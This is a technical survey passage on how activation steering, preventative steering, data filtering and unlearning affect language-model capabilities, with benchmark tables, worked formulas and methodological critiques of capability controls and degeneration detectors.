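| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
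|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Uniform steering | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

With honesty steering, StTP lowered the MMLU score by about 16 points, more than uniform steering did. Herbster and colleagues found that ordinary text, including exam questions, lies near or below the honesty threshold in this model. The classifier was trained to separate honest from dishonest answers, and this training didn't determine where neutral text should fall. StTP therefore treated many tokens in exam questions as dishonest and moved them all the way to the target. StMP moves tokens near the threshold only slightly, so it lowered the score by only 3.3 points.

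Results from a second model support this explanation. In Qwen3.6 27B, StTP changed MMLU accuracy by no more than about 0.6 points under honesty steering, so the method does not always cause large losses. Researchers could check for the problem before steering by measuring where a sample of ordinary text falls relative to the threshold.

Weaker steering doesn't seem to explain why StMP reduces capability less, even though it restored less honesty than StTP (62 points compared with 77). On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, StMP raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 75.5%, almost as much as uniform steering, which raised it to 77.1%. StMP lowered Llama's MMLU score by only about three points, compared with about 13 for uniform steering.

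The MMLU results also affect how to interpret another experiment in the same paper. Several copies of the model played a game in which two impostors try to deceive their crewmates. The crewmates won 49% of games without steering, 95% when StTP steered the impostors towards honesty, and 80% with StMP. The researchers attributed the change to honesty because, they wrote, neither method measurably reduces capability, but StTP did reduce it on this model. An impostor that plays badly also loses more often, so the damage may explain part of the rise to 95%. The StMP result is better evidence that honesty made the difference. The crewmates' win rate also rose with Qwen, whose capability StTP reduced only slightly.

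Multiple-choice scores could miss a loss in open-ended answers, so Herbster and colleagues also used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's. A win rate of 50% means that steering made the answers neither better nor worse. When they steered Llama away from toxic language, StMP's win rate stayed between 49% and 53% at every strength. Uniform steering's win rate was 37% at its lowest strength and 6% at the strength they chose for reducing toxicity. Toxicity is a fairer test than the first two behaviours because they had not used it when developing the two methods.

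### Learning when to steer

Another approach is to teach the steering system what neutral text looks like. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues did this with a method they call DSAS, which can adjust the strength of many existing steering methods. Their 2026 paper, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describes a gate, a classifier that gives each token a number g between 0 and 1. For a vector method such as CAA, steering becomes

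x' = x + g(x)αv

A token with g = 0 stays unchanged, and a token with g = 1 gets the full vector. To reduce toxic language, the researchers trained the gate on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless control sentences, which represent text that steering should leave alone. They used a separate classifier for each layer.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAA reduced the toxicity score from 29.4% to 14.2%, and CAA with DSAS reduced it to 9.8%. MMLU accuracy was 74.2% without steering and 73.0% with either method. The MMLU scores are similar partly because the researchers chose, for each method, the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity while lowering MMLU by at most 3% and worsening the prediction of Wikipedia text by at most 5%. The difference in toxicity is more informative, since DSAS reduced toxicity further within the same limits.

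DSAS's advantage over other selective methods is less clear at these settings. CAST, an earlier method that makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to steer, reached a toxicity score of 11.1% on the same model with MMLU at 74.3%, no lower than the baseline. But when Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared the methods across a range of steering strengths, DSAS generally gave a better trade-off. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adding DSAS to CAA or ITI also preserved more HellaSwag accuracy at a given level of toxicity.

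Gates also change what a capability control measures. If the gate stays closed during an exam question, the vector has almost no effect. An unchanged MMLU score then shows mainly that the gate correctly classified the questions as harmless, and is little evidence of how well the model works when the gate is open.

One DSAS experiment steered a model away from the subject of bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. With CAA alone, the model continued a fairy-tale opening about an old man and his two sons with text about computer code. Adding DSAS's gate protected this unrelated text, and the fairy tale continued normally. But the gate did not protect the model's writing where steering was active. When the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, CAA with DSAS produced a muddled passage about text files.

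This is a single example, and DSAS combined with two other steering methods wrote more sensible continuations about cheese and apples. To test such cases systematically, researchers could put ordinary questions in contexts that open the gate, such as a request to summarise an abusive message, and compare the answers with and without steering.

### Adding the vector during training instead

Fine-tuning a model on flawed data, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, can make it more sycophantic or more prone to inventing facts, and can even make it express malicious views. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program studied these changes with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, computed in much the same way as CAA vectors.

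One remedy is to fine-tune the model as usual and then subtract the persona vector for the unwanted trait whenever the model runs. "Persona Vectors" found that this reduced unwanted traits but could also lower MMLU scores. It therefore proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector only during fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model gives the answers in the training data. If those answers express a trait such as malice, one way to fit them is to change the weights so that the model acquires the trait. Adding a vector for malice during training helps prevent this because the vector already pushes the activations in that direction, so fitting the answers requires less change to the weights. After training, the model runs without the vector, so nothing disturbs its activations in use.

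The researchers reported that preventative steering caused little or no loss on MMLU. A reader on the forum where they announced the work questioned this, citing the researchers' chart for the trait "evil". At a steering strength of 1, the trait score fell from about 90% to 50%, and MMLU accuracy fell from about 58% to 50%. If these approximate chart readings are right, the model lost about a quarter of its lead over random guessing while the trait was only partly suppressed. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test was very small.

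The researchers later published *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, which tests the method on different data. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Such training can increase hallucination, because the model's existing knowledge supports a new fact no more than an invented one. The model could learn the specific facts, or it could come to make unsupported claims more often.

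The two kinds of steering were compared at strengths that brought hallucination back to its level before training. The original model answered 6% of questions about the new facts correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93%. Subtracting the vector at run time reduced accuracy to 37%, keeping 31 of the 87 points gained in training, while preventative steering left it at 79%, keeping 73 points.

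This comparison is stronger than most because it matches the methods on hallucination. However, some of the lost accuracy may not reflect lost knowledge. Steering against hallucination could make a model more reluctant to answer, and a judge that checks for the correct fact would mark "I don't know" as wrong. Counting such replies separately would show how much of the drop came from reluctance to answer rather than lost knowledge.

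MMLU accuracy held up under preventative steering at all tested strengths, even though accuracy on the new facts fell by 14 points. MMLU covers knowledge the model acquired before the fine-tuning, so it is a poor test of whether the fine-tuning worked. When researchers modify a training process, they need one control for older abilities and another for what the training was meant to teach.

In the follow-up, the researchers also tested data that does not produce unwanted traits, such as correct medical advice, and again found a negligible effect on MMLU. In an earlier forum reply, they had reported a preliminary run with the "evil" vector in which MMLU accuracy was 72.4% in the original model, 68.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 72.3% after the same fine-tuning with preventative steering. Both fine-tuned versions made medical mistakes 4% of the time, down from 12%.

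Preventative steering had no visible effect on MMLU compared with the original model, but it appears to have prevented a loss of 3.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Reporting both baselines separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of steering. A single training run can't establish a benefit of that size, because scores can vary between runs on the same data.

These experiments support the claim that preventative steering lowers MMLU scores only slightly when the training data is new facts or harmless medical data. They do not explain the eight-point drop in the chart, which the follow-up does not discuss. The capability loss from preventative steering may depend on the training data, the trait and the steering strength, so one favourable result does not establish that the next application will be harmless.

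### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour with a written instruction or ordinary fine-tuning. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared these alternatives with activation steering in a test suite called SteerScope. The paper tested 19 kinds of activation steering, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

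The task was to make the models bring a given concept into their answers, such as mentioning tennis in advice on baking. The researchers used 500 concepts for most methods, and a judge model rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept on a scale from 0 to 2.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures the intended effect, and eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the user's instruction and fluency, both rated from 0 to 2 by the judge;
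- MMLU, language understanding, mathematics and the ability to follow precise formatting instructions;
- TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, vulnerability to harmful requests and needless refusal of harmless ones.

The other three measure how well a method works in other languages, how many training examples it needs and how much its effect varies with the choice of examples.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide the loss on each metric by the range of its scale and average the results:

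composite side effect = (1/11) Σ (lossⱼ / rangeⱼ)

A value of 0.10 means that the eleven metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges. Gains on one metric can offset losses on another.

The main baseline was a prompt that another language model wrote for each concept. In both Gemma models, no activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompt without a larger composite side effect. The most effective steering method, A-PSR, raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR acts at every layer and learns both a steering direction and a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token.

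The next table shows results from a separate test of the 9-billion-parameter model on English instructions. The figures are changes from the unmodified model's scores on the judge's 0-to-2 scales. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights, while full fine-tuning updates the model's own weights. DiffMean subtracts one average activation from another, much as CAA does.

| Method | Concept expression | Relevance | Fluency |
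|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | +1.45 | −0.51 | +0.03 |
| A-PSR | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| LoRA | +0.82 | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | +0.86 | −0.53 | −0.21 |
| DiffMean | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 |

DiffMean did much worse than the tailored prompt on all three measures. Across the results, vectors computed directly from average activations, as in DiffMean, generally had a worse trade-off than trained steering methods. On this model, both kinds of fine-tuning also expressed the concepts less strongly than the tailored prompt and reduced relevance more.

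Prompts can also have large side effects. The fixed prompt told the model to bring in the concept even if the answer made no sense, and relevance fell by half a point. A-PSR expressed the concept almost as much with less than half of that loss. The finding therefore applies to one good prompt for each concept and does not show that every prompt beats every steering method. Researchers can also increase the strength of steering when a prompt does not go far enough, if they accept more side effects.

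Averaging eleven metrics requires deciding how much each one matters. Yang and colleagues tested a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat the tailored prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When weights were drawn evenly from all possible combinations, the prompt was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of cases. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, it was unbeaten in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that does better.

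The suite includes 20 MMLU questions for each concept, which gives 10,000 answers for most methods at each strength. That is enough to detect a small average loss over 500 concepts, but 20 questions are far too few to assess a single steering vector. The mathematics control uses only the easiest of its benchmark's five levels, so it could miss damage to harder reasoning.

Weak steering sometimes produces small gains, and Soo and colleagues suggested that the steering vector might act as helpful noise. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues also saw MMLU gains at low strengths in the smaller Gemma model, but the gains disappeared or became losses when they reversed the vectors. Noise should help about equally in either direction, so the gains more likely depend on a relationship between the particular concept and the questions.

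Side effects tended to be larger outside English. Yang and colleagues gave the smaller model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, relevance fell more in these languages, although most methods expressed the concept about as well as in English. With DiffMean, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages. The standard versions of MMLU, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA are in English, so testing on them could not reveal this damage.

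DiffMean kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few training examples, while A-PSR and LoRA needed more. A-PSR's results also changed when the researchers used a different set of 24 examples. The tailored prompt did not depend on these examples.

Two features of the design limit what the comparison implies for safety. First, most methods steered at layer 20 in both models, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger. A method might have done better at a layer chosen for it. Second, the concepts were mostly ordinary topics. Forcing an unrelated topic into an answer makes the answer less relevant almost by definition, but making a model more honest need not make its answers less relevant.

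A helpful system prompt offers little protection if an attacker can replace it, a weakness that SteerScope was not built to measure. In Herbster and colleagues' experiments, the prompt told the model to be dishonest, and steering still restored much of its honesty. Where the developer controls the prompt, SteerScope's results are a good reason to try a well-written instruction first and to compare any steering method against it.

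### Removing knowledge from the training data

Data filtering happens much earlier than the other interventions. *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether filtering could keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons without harming other abilities.

Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary. About 8% of the documents in the main training set contained enough of these terms to be flagged. The strongest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder version passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which kept those it classified as harmless. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so differences between them are not due to the amount of training text.

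MMLU includes virology and related subjects, so the researchers split it rather than use the overall score. Their general control excludes four of the 57 subjects: virology, medical genetics, high-school biology and college biology. The two biology subjects form a separate control because they are close to the removed material but harmless and worth keeping. Virology and medical genetics are in neither control because they overlap too much with the target.

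The four excluded subjects have 720 test questions, about 5% of MMLU. If a model starts at 60% in every subject and an intervention reduces only these four to chance (25%), the overall score falls by 35 × 0.05, or about 1.8 points. Without the split, a researcher might mistake this drop for general damage.

The opposite error is also possible. High-school and college biology together make up 454 questions, about 3% of the benchmark. If the filter removed too much and accuracy in these two subjects fell by ten points, the overall score would drop by only 0.3 points. Scoring the two subjects separately would reveal the harm to ordinary biology.

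The researchers added three controls from outside MMLU: HellaSwag, PIQA (a test of physical common sense) and LAMBADA. They observed that filtering substantially reduced the models' knowledge of the target subject without degrading unrelated capabilities. The range of controls is useful because filtering removed 8% of the training documents, which could in principle affect general language ability as well as knowledge of biology.

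A small loss in harmless biology is still hard to rule out with 454 questions. Even at a flip rate of 14%, a paired test of that size has only a 31% chance of detecting a two-point drop. Models trained separately from scratch are likely to disagree on more questions than a model and its compressed copy, which would lower that chance further. Training a second unfiltered model would show how much scores vary without filtering, but this is expensive at this scale.

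Multiple-choice tests can overstate how much of the removed knowledge a model still has. The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology relevant to weapons, and found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In another version, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models scored at about chance.

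### Removing knowledge after training

*Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a finished model on two collections of text. On harmless text, the training keeps the model's activations close to their original values. On text about the unwanted subject, it pushes them in directions unrelated to the original ones, so that later layers can no longer use the information.

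Circuit breaking and filtering both had minor effects on the general benchmarks, but the effects of filtering held up much better under fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about the removed subject. Two interventions with similar scores on capability controls can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist fine-tuning.

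The methods also differed when the researchers supplied a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models could use it to answer questions about dangerous biology, which is a weakness if users can search the web. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking often could not, which is good for safety. But if circuit breaking makes a model worse at reading biology papers in general, it could hinder harmless research. MMLU would be unlikely to show this because its questions don't include a paper to read. A suitable control would be a set of questions about abstracts from harmless areas of biology.

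Other unlearning methods have done worse. The researchers left out one, TAR, partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They chose circuit breaking as a strong method for comparison, so its results are not typical of unlearning as a whole.

Safety training for reasoning models needs another kind of control. Letter scoring on MMLU involves no written reasoning, so it could miss damage to a model's ability to complete a long chain of reasoning. Researchers need problems that the model solves in writing and that are hard enough for the steps to matter, with the same length limit before and after training. Recording solution length would also help show whether a model that has learned to refuse briefly has begun to shorten its reasoning on harmless problems.

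## Why does very strong steering make a model repeat itself, and do the benchmarks notice?

Very strong steering makes a model repeat itself because the added vector dominates the residual stream. The later layers then receive almost the same input at every step, regardless of the text so far, and produce almost the same next-token probabilities. Scores usually drop sharply on benchmarks that require a written answer. The repetition can go undetected with letter scoring, which compares only the probabilities of the answer letters.

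Researchers use the word degeneration for the breakdown of generated text into repeated tokens, loops or fragments without meaning.

### What happens to the text as the strength rises

Weak steering changes the tone or topic of an answer but leaves it usable. As the strength increases, the answer becomes less relevant or less accurate, then starts repeating itself. At the extreme, it may be a single token repeated over and over.

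Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tracked this process in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, using summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered 13 models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic, using vectors computed as in CAA at strengths from −5 to 5.

Summary quality fell substantially in every model when the steering strength went beyond 2 in either direction. At first the models invented facts that suited the vector. For example, a summary steered towards a cheerful tone might report good news that the article does not contain. This happened more with sentiment than with readability, which concerns style more than content. At still higher strengths, the summaries turned into repeated words associated with the vector.

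Steering toward toxicity was the most fragile case. The models' safety training kept the summaries almost free of toxic language until the steering strength reached about 2, and by then text quality had already dropped sharply. Many of the toxic outputs were loops of toxic words instead of summaries. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that ruined smaller models' text.

### How a large vector drowns out the context

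Each later layer normalises the residual stream vector, rescaling it to a standard length, before using it. A long steering vector therefore reduces the original content's share of the layer's input without making that input larger.

A simplified case shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a chemistry question and a fairy tale produce perpendicular activations x₁ and x₂, each of length L. Steering adds the same vector u to both. This vector is perpendicular to both activations and has length ηL, where η is the relative strength.

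Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from 0 for perpendicular vectors to 1 for identical directions. It equals the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Because x₁, x₂ and u are all perpendicular, the only part of the dot product that remains is u · u, which is η²L². Each steered vector has length L√(1 + η²), so

cosine = η²L² / (L²(1 + η²)) = η² / (1 + η²)

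The two activations had zero similarity before steering. The table shows their similarity afterwards and the fraction of the standard length that the original content keeps after normalisation, 1/√(1 + η²).

| Relative strength η | Original content after normalisation | Similarity of the two contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
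| 5 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

At a relative strength of 0.2, the later layers still receive clearly different inputs for the chemistry question and the fairy tale, which fits the small MMLU losses that Yu and colleagues measured at that strength. At a relative strength of 5, the two inputs are nearly the same.

Normally, each new token in an answer changes the context and so changes the probabilities for the next one. If the steering vector outweighs the context, these probabilities barely change from one step to the next. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, then picks the same one again and again. Random sampling keeps drawing from the same short list, which produces a jumble of related words.

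The table shows why the context fades, but it can't be used to predict the strength at which a particular model breaks down, because the calculation omits several factors. Activations from unrelated texts are usually not perpendicular, because they share a common component, and a real steering vector may overlap with the context. The layers after the steered one also add their own updates, which can restore some of the lost information. If steering starts only after the prompt, those layers can still use attention to draw on the unsteered prompt tokens. Even a small remaining difference between two inputs may be enough for a later layer to act on.

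### What theory predicts about steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming perpendicular activations. They prove that as α grows without limit, the scores a transformer gives to possible next tokens approach

LN(v)Wᵀ

Here LN is the final normalisation, v is the steering vector and W is the matrix that turns the final vector into one score per token. The prompt does not appear in the formula.

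The proof relies on normalisation. Each later layer normalises its input, so the update it adds stays below a fixed size however large α becomes. The steering vector persists to the end of the model because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it. As α grows, αv becomes far larger than everything else in the stream, and the final normalisation leaves only its direction. The proof assumes that steering applies at every token.

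To study ordinary strengths, the researchers use a much simpler model with no normalisation and no layers after the steered one. It has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. In this model, steering changes the probability of token z after context c to

p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z' | c) exp(αM(z'))

M(z) measures how strongly a token is associated with the target concept. It is the token's average log-probability in examples that show the concept, minus its average in examples that do not. The denominator sums over all tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1.

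In an invented example with only three tokens, let M be 2 for "joy", 1 for "happy" and 0 for "the". Steering towards joy then gives these probabilities:

| Token | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 1.0% | 25.9% | 93.9% | over 99.9% |
| happy | 9.0% | 31.5% | 5.7% | under 0.1% |
| the | 90.0% | 42.6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

The probability of "happy" rises at first, then falls as probability shifts to "joy". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and fall this way, and that tokens related to the concept peak at higher strengths than unrelated ones. So there can be a useful range of strengths in which the model favours the concept but still has many words to choose from. Above that range, almost all the probability goes to the few tokens with the highest M.

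The researchers tested these predictions on 11 transformers with up to eight billion parameters and 12 concepts. At α = 200, the ten most probable next tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For sycophancy they included "brilliant", "superior" and "absolutely". Most of the tokens they tracked rose and then fell, as predicted, and a few kept rising. (A strength of 200 is not comparable with the strengths of 1 or 2 in other studies, because the vectors differ in length.)

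The match was weaker for steering in early layers, where the dominant tokens often had little to do with the concept. In some cases the most probable token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the text degenerated into punctuation. The tokens with the highest M took over when steering was applied in the last layer, but generally not in the middle layers. This is unsurprising, since the simple model has no later layers that could change the vector's effect.

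The theory also covers general performance, which the researchers measured with cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text. It is higher when a model predicts the text less well. Near zero strength, the predicted increase is

ΔCE ≈ ½Vα²

where V is an average of the variance of M across contexts. Halving a small strength should therefore cut the damage to a quarter. On a million tokens of web text, the increase did have this U shape near zero, then levelled off at high strengths. It levels off because predictions that no longer depend on the text cannot become any less dependent on it. MMLU accuracy also fell as the researchers steered more strongly towards "evil".

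Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance. They derive this by assuming that the model already predicts its data perfectly, so any change makes its predictions worse. A real model makes errors, and a small push could correct some of them on a particular benchmark. The U shape is still a good reason to expect losses in both directions, such as those Sauter and Schirmer found on MMLU.

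### Why a loop keeps going

Fading context explains a single repeated token better than a repeated sentence. Each word in a repeated sentence depends on the words before it, so some of the context must still affect the model's output. Such loops can sustain themselves because each repetition makes the next one more likely.

Language models are good at copying patterns from their context, which is useful when a name or format recurs. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Once a sentence has appeared twice, the context is strong evidence that it will appear again.

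Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for other components that respond to loops. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models and compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before a loop began with its activity in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and the strongest ones grew more active as the loop continued.

Switching these neurons off removed up to about a quarter of the loops, or 35% with the best settings. Increasing their activity produced loops in texts that had none. In one case the model finished its sentence, then began to copy text from before the intervention. But increasing the activity of randomly chosen neurons also produced many loops, though fewer. Disturbing a model's activations, as a steering vector does, can therefore cause repetition even if the disturbance has nothing to do with copying.

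Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. They studied pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it cheaper to run, but the analysis applies to any change in the next-token probabilities. At each step inside a loop, the chance of continuing is

a / (a + e)

where a is the total probability of tokens that continue the loop and e is the total for tokens that leave it. Only tokens probable enough for the program to sample count towards either total.

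If a is 0.80 and e is 0.10, the chance of continuing is 89% per token, and the chance of staying in the loop for 20 tokens is about 9%. If steering reduces e to 0.01, those chances rise to 99% and 78%. A vector that concentrates probability on a few tokens can easily do this, because it takes probability away from the alternatives.

Changing the first few tokens of a loop often prevents it. Lee and colleagues took looping texts from an unpruned Llama model and replaced the first two tokens of each loop with other highly probable ones. The share of degenerate texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with random sampling. Such replacements would probably prevent fewer loops under very strong steering, because the same vector pushes on every later token too.

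Both starting figures come from an unaltered model. Lazaridis and colleagues likewise found that an unsteered Gemma 4 model looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. Researchers therefore need to measure repetition in the baseline as well, with the same prompts and decoding method, before attributing loops to steering.

### Which layers are most fragile

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) measured repetition layer by layer, using steering vectors meant to switch the language of a model's answers, for example from English to Chinese or the reverse. The study covered seven models with about one billion to 27 billion parameters and roughly 1.3 million generated texts.

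Srivastav steered every layer in turn for 20 combinations of model and direction. With strong enough steering, all 20 showed some form of breakdown in the later layers, starting at a median of about three-quarters of the way through the model. In 19 of the 20, the entropy of the output also fell when those layers were steered, meaning the text used a narrower range of tokens. The last layer was clearly the worst in only 12, so avoiding it alone would not solve the problem.

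Even a single model could break down in different ways. Strong late steering of Qwen 3.5 2B towards English caused both repetition and very concentrated probabilities. Steering it towards Chinese could make the text highly repetitive without concentrating the probabilities as much. Researchers who monitor only entropy could miss this second kind of breakdown.

Late layers may be more fragile because few layers remain to correct the disturbance. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, because the same α produced different relative strengths in different layers, and Srivastav notes that degenerate text was more common at high relative strengths. The outputs were also only 40 tokens long, too short to show loops that start later.

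### How letter scoring can miss the collapse

Letter scoring ignores every token except the answer letters, so a question can count as correct even when the model would almost never write the right letter.

In this invented example, which follows the formula from Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simple model, the correct answer to a question is B. Strong steering towards joy (α = 15) multiplies the weight of the token "joy" (M = 1) by about 3.3 million and does not change the ratios between all other tokens (M = 0).

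| Next token | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.03% |
| B (correct) | 60% | 0.18% |
| C | 20% | 0.06% |
| D | 5% | 0.02% |
| joy | 0.01% | 99.70% |
| All others | 4.99% | 0.02% |

B is still three times as probable as C, so the program marks the question correct, even though the model would write "joy joy joy" if someone asked it the question. If the same thing happened on every question, the MMLU score would not change.

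The ranking survives because the vector affects all four letters equally. An equal effect is plausible at moderately high strengths, since there is no obvious reason why a vector for joy would affect B and C differently. A simple check is to add up the probabilities of the four letters before and after steering. In the example, the total falls from 95% to 0.3%. Researchers have to use the raw probabilities, because rescaling the four to add up to 100% would hide the fall.

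HellaSwag has the same weakness when a program scores it by the likelihood the model assigns to each whole ending. Steering could make all four endings a billion times less likely, and the right one could still rank first.

At extreme steering strengths, the damage shows up even in letter scoring. Once the probabilities no longer depend on the prompt, the same letter has the highest probability on every question. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the score is 25%. Counting the recorded letters would confirm the cause. A model that already scored near chance would show little or no drop.

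Scores can fall well below chance when the model has to write its answer, because a reply with no recognisable answer counts as wrong. In general,

score = share of replies with a valid answer × accuracy among those replies

Srivastav tested this with 200 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while steering Qwen 3.5 2B from English to Chinese.

| Condition | Replies with reasoning in Chinese | Valid answers | Score |
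|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under strong steering, the model gave no valid answers, so it scored zero and was useless for this task. It may still have known some of the science, and letter scoring might have detected that.

Under moderate steering, 174 of the 200 replies had a valid answer, and 92.5% of those were right, about the same as without steering. Most of the loss therefore came from the 26 replies that did not end in a usable answer. The 92.5% figure excludes those replies, so it may miss some lost ability if steering was more likely to disrupt the harder questions.

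When a benchmark scores generated answers, the length limit must also give the model enough space to reach its answer. Lazaridis and colleagues left MMLU out of their benchmarks because its standard settings allowed only a short answer. The Gemma 4 models tended to begin with an explanation, so the limit cut them off before they gave the answer letter. A steered model that had become wordier could lose points in the same way, even if it had lost no knowledge or coherence.

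### Detecting degenerate text

Multiple-choice scores can miss degeneration, so researchers also need to examine text the steered model writes. The simplest detectors search for repeated n-grams (sequences of n tokens). Hiraoka and Inui counted a text as repetitive if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. A related measure, Distinct-2, divides the number of different word pairs in a text by the total number of pairs. It was the measure most sensitive to moderate damage in Braun and colleagues' summaries.

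Lee and colleagues instead measure how much of the text a single phrase takes up:

coverage = (number of occurrences × phrase length) / text length

They calculate coverage for every phrase of a fixed length, take the highest value and call the text degenerate if it exceeds a threshold. Coverage distinguishes text dominated by a repeated phrase from text that repeats a phrase only a few times, such as a song with a chorus.

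Suppose a reply has 200 tokens. The first 80 are ordinary text, and the rest are one ten-token sentence repeated 12 times. Both coverage and the share of distinct token pairs reveal the loop, because the repeated sentence covers 60% of the reply and only about 90 of the 199 pairs of neighbouring tokens (45%) are distinct.

Perplexity can point the wrong way. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

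perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pᵢ)

where T is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Lower values usually indicate more fluent text. But a model that has seen a sentence several times expects it again, and Lee and colleagues observed that the probability of repeated tokens rises as a loop continues. If each ordinary token in the 200-token reply has a probability of 0.1 and each repeated token has 0.95, the perplexity is about 2.9. A reply made up entirely of ordinary text would have a perplexity of 10, so the loop looks much more fluent.

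Measuring perplexity on fixed text written by people avoids this trap, but it doesn't test how the model continues from its own mistakes. Lee and colleagues report that pruning can leave perplexity and task accuracy largely unchanged while making repetition much worse. In their test, pruned and retrained Llama models degenerated in about 63% of texts with greedy decoding, compared with 26.6% before pruning. Steering could also make repetition much worse without changing perplexity or accuracy much.

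Exact matching misses loops in which each repetition is slightly different. When a Gemma 4 model listed the constellations, the first 47 entries were mostly right, but it wrote Volans for all 41 entries from 48 to 88. Each line was numbered correctly, so no two were identical. Lazaridis and colleagues catch such lists by removing the numbers and looking for at least four consecutive lines with the same content. They also flag any sequence of 5 to 40 tokens that repeats at least three times at the end of a reply.

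They compared this detector with human judgments of 81 replies. About 88% of the replies it flagged were real loops, and it found about 82% of the loops people identified. It would not reliably catch a model that keeps rephrasing the same doubt without resolving it. The larger Gemma 4 models did this when they were allowed longer answers.

Failure to stop is a useful sign of repetition. A model normally ends its reply with a special token, but a model caught in a loop may continue until it reaches the length limit. Counting the replies that reach the limit requires no judgment about their content. The limit has to be generous, because many good replies would also reach a short one, such as the 40 tokens in Srivastav's experiments.

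A coherence score from a judge model can catch problems that counting repeated text cannot, such as a fluent answer that has nothing to do with the question. It may still miss invented facts, because a false summary can be coherent. Srivastav examined 18 replies from Qwen 3.5 2B that had switched from Chinese to English with very little repetition. A judge that compared them with the unsteered replies found that only 13 kept the original facts and two contradicted them. Checking for this kind of damage requires a source text or a reference answer.

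Decoding settings also affect what these detectors can find. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, which breaks many loops without repairing the model. When Lazaridis and colleagues set a strong penalty on Gemma 4 E4B, it began to replace a valid command in the programming language Rust with an invented one, because it had already used the real command. Of 30 attempts at one program, 22 ran to the length limit with increasingly broken code. A weaker penalty did not affect the code. If researchers test a steered model with a repetition penalty, they may see few loops and underestimate the damage.

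### When graders count degenerate text as success

Researchers usually choose a steering strength using an automatic measure of the target behaviour. Many of these measures respond to individual words or characters, which a collapsed model can still produce in large numbers. In Srivastav's ARC-Easy test, strong steering scored perfectly on switching to Chinese but produced no usable answers.

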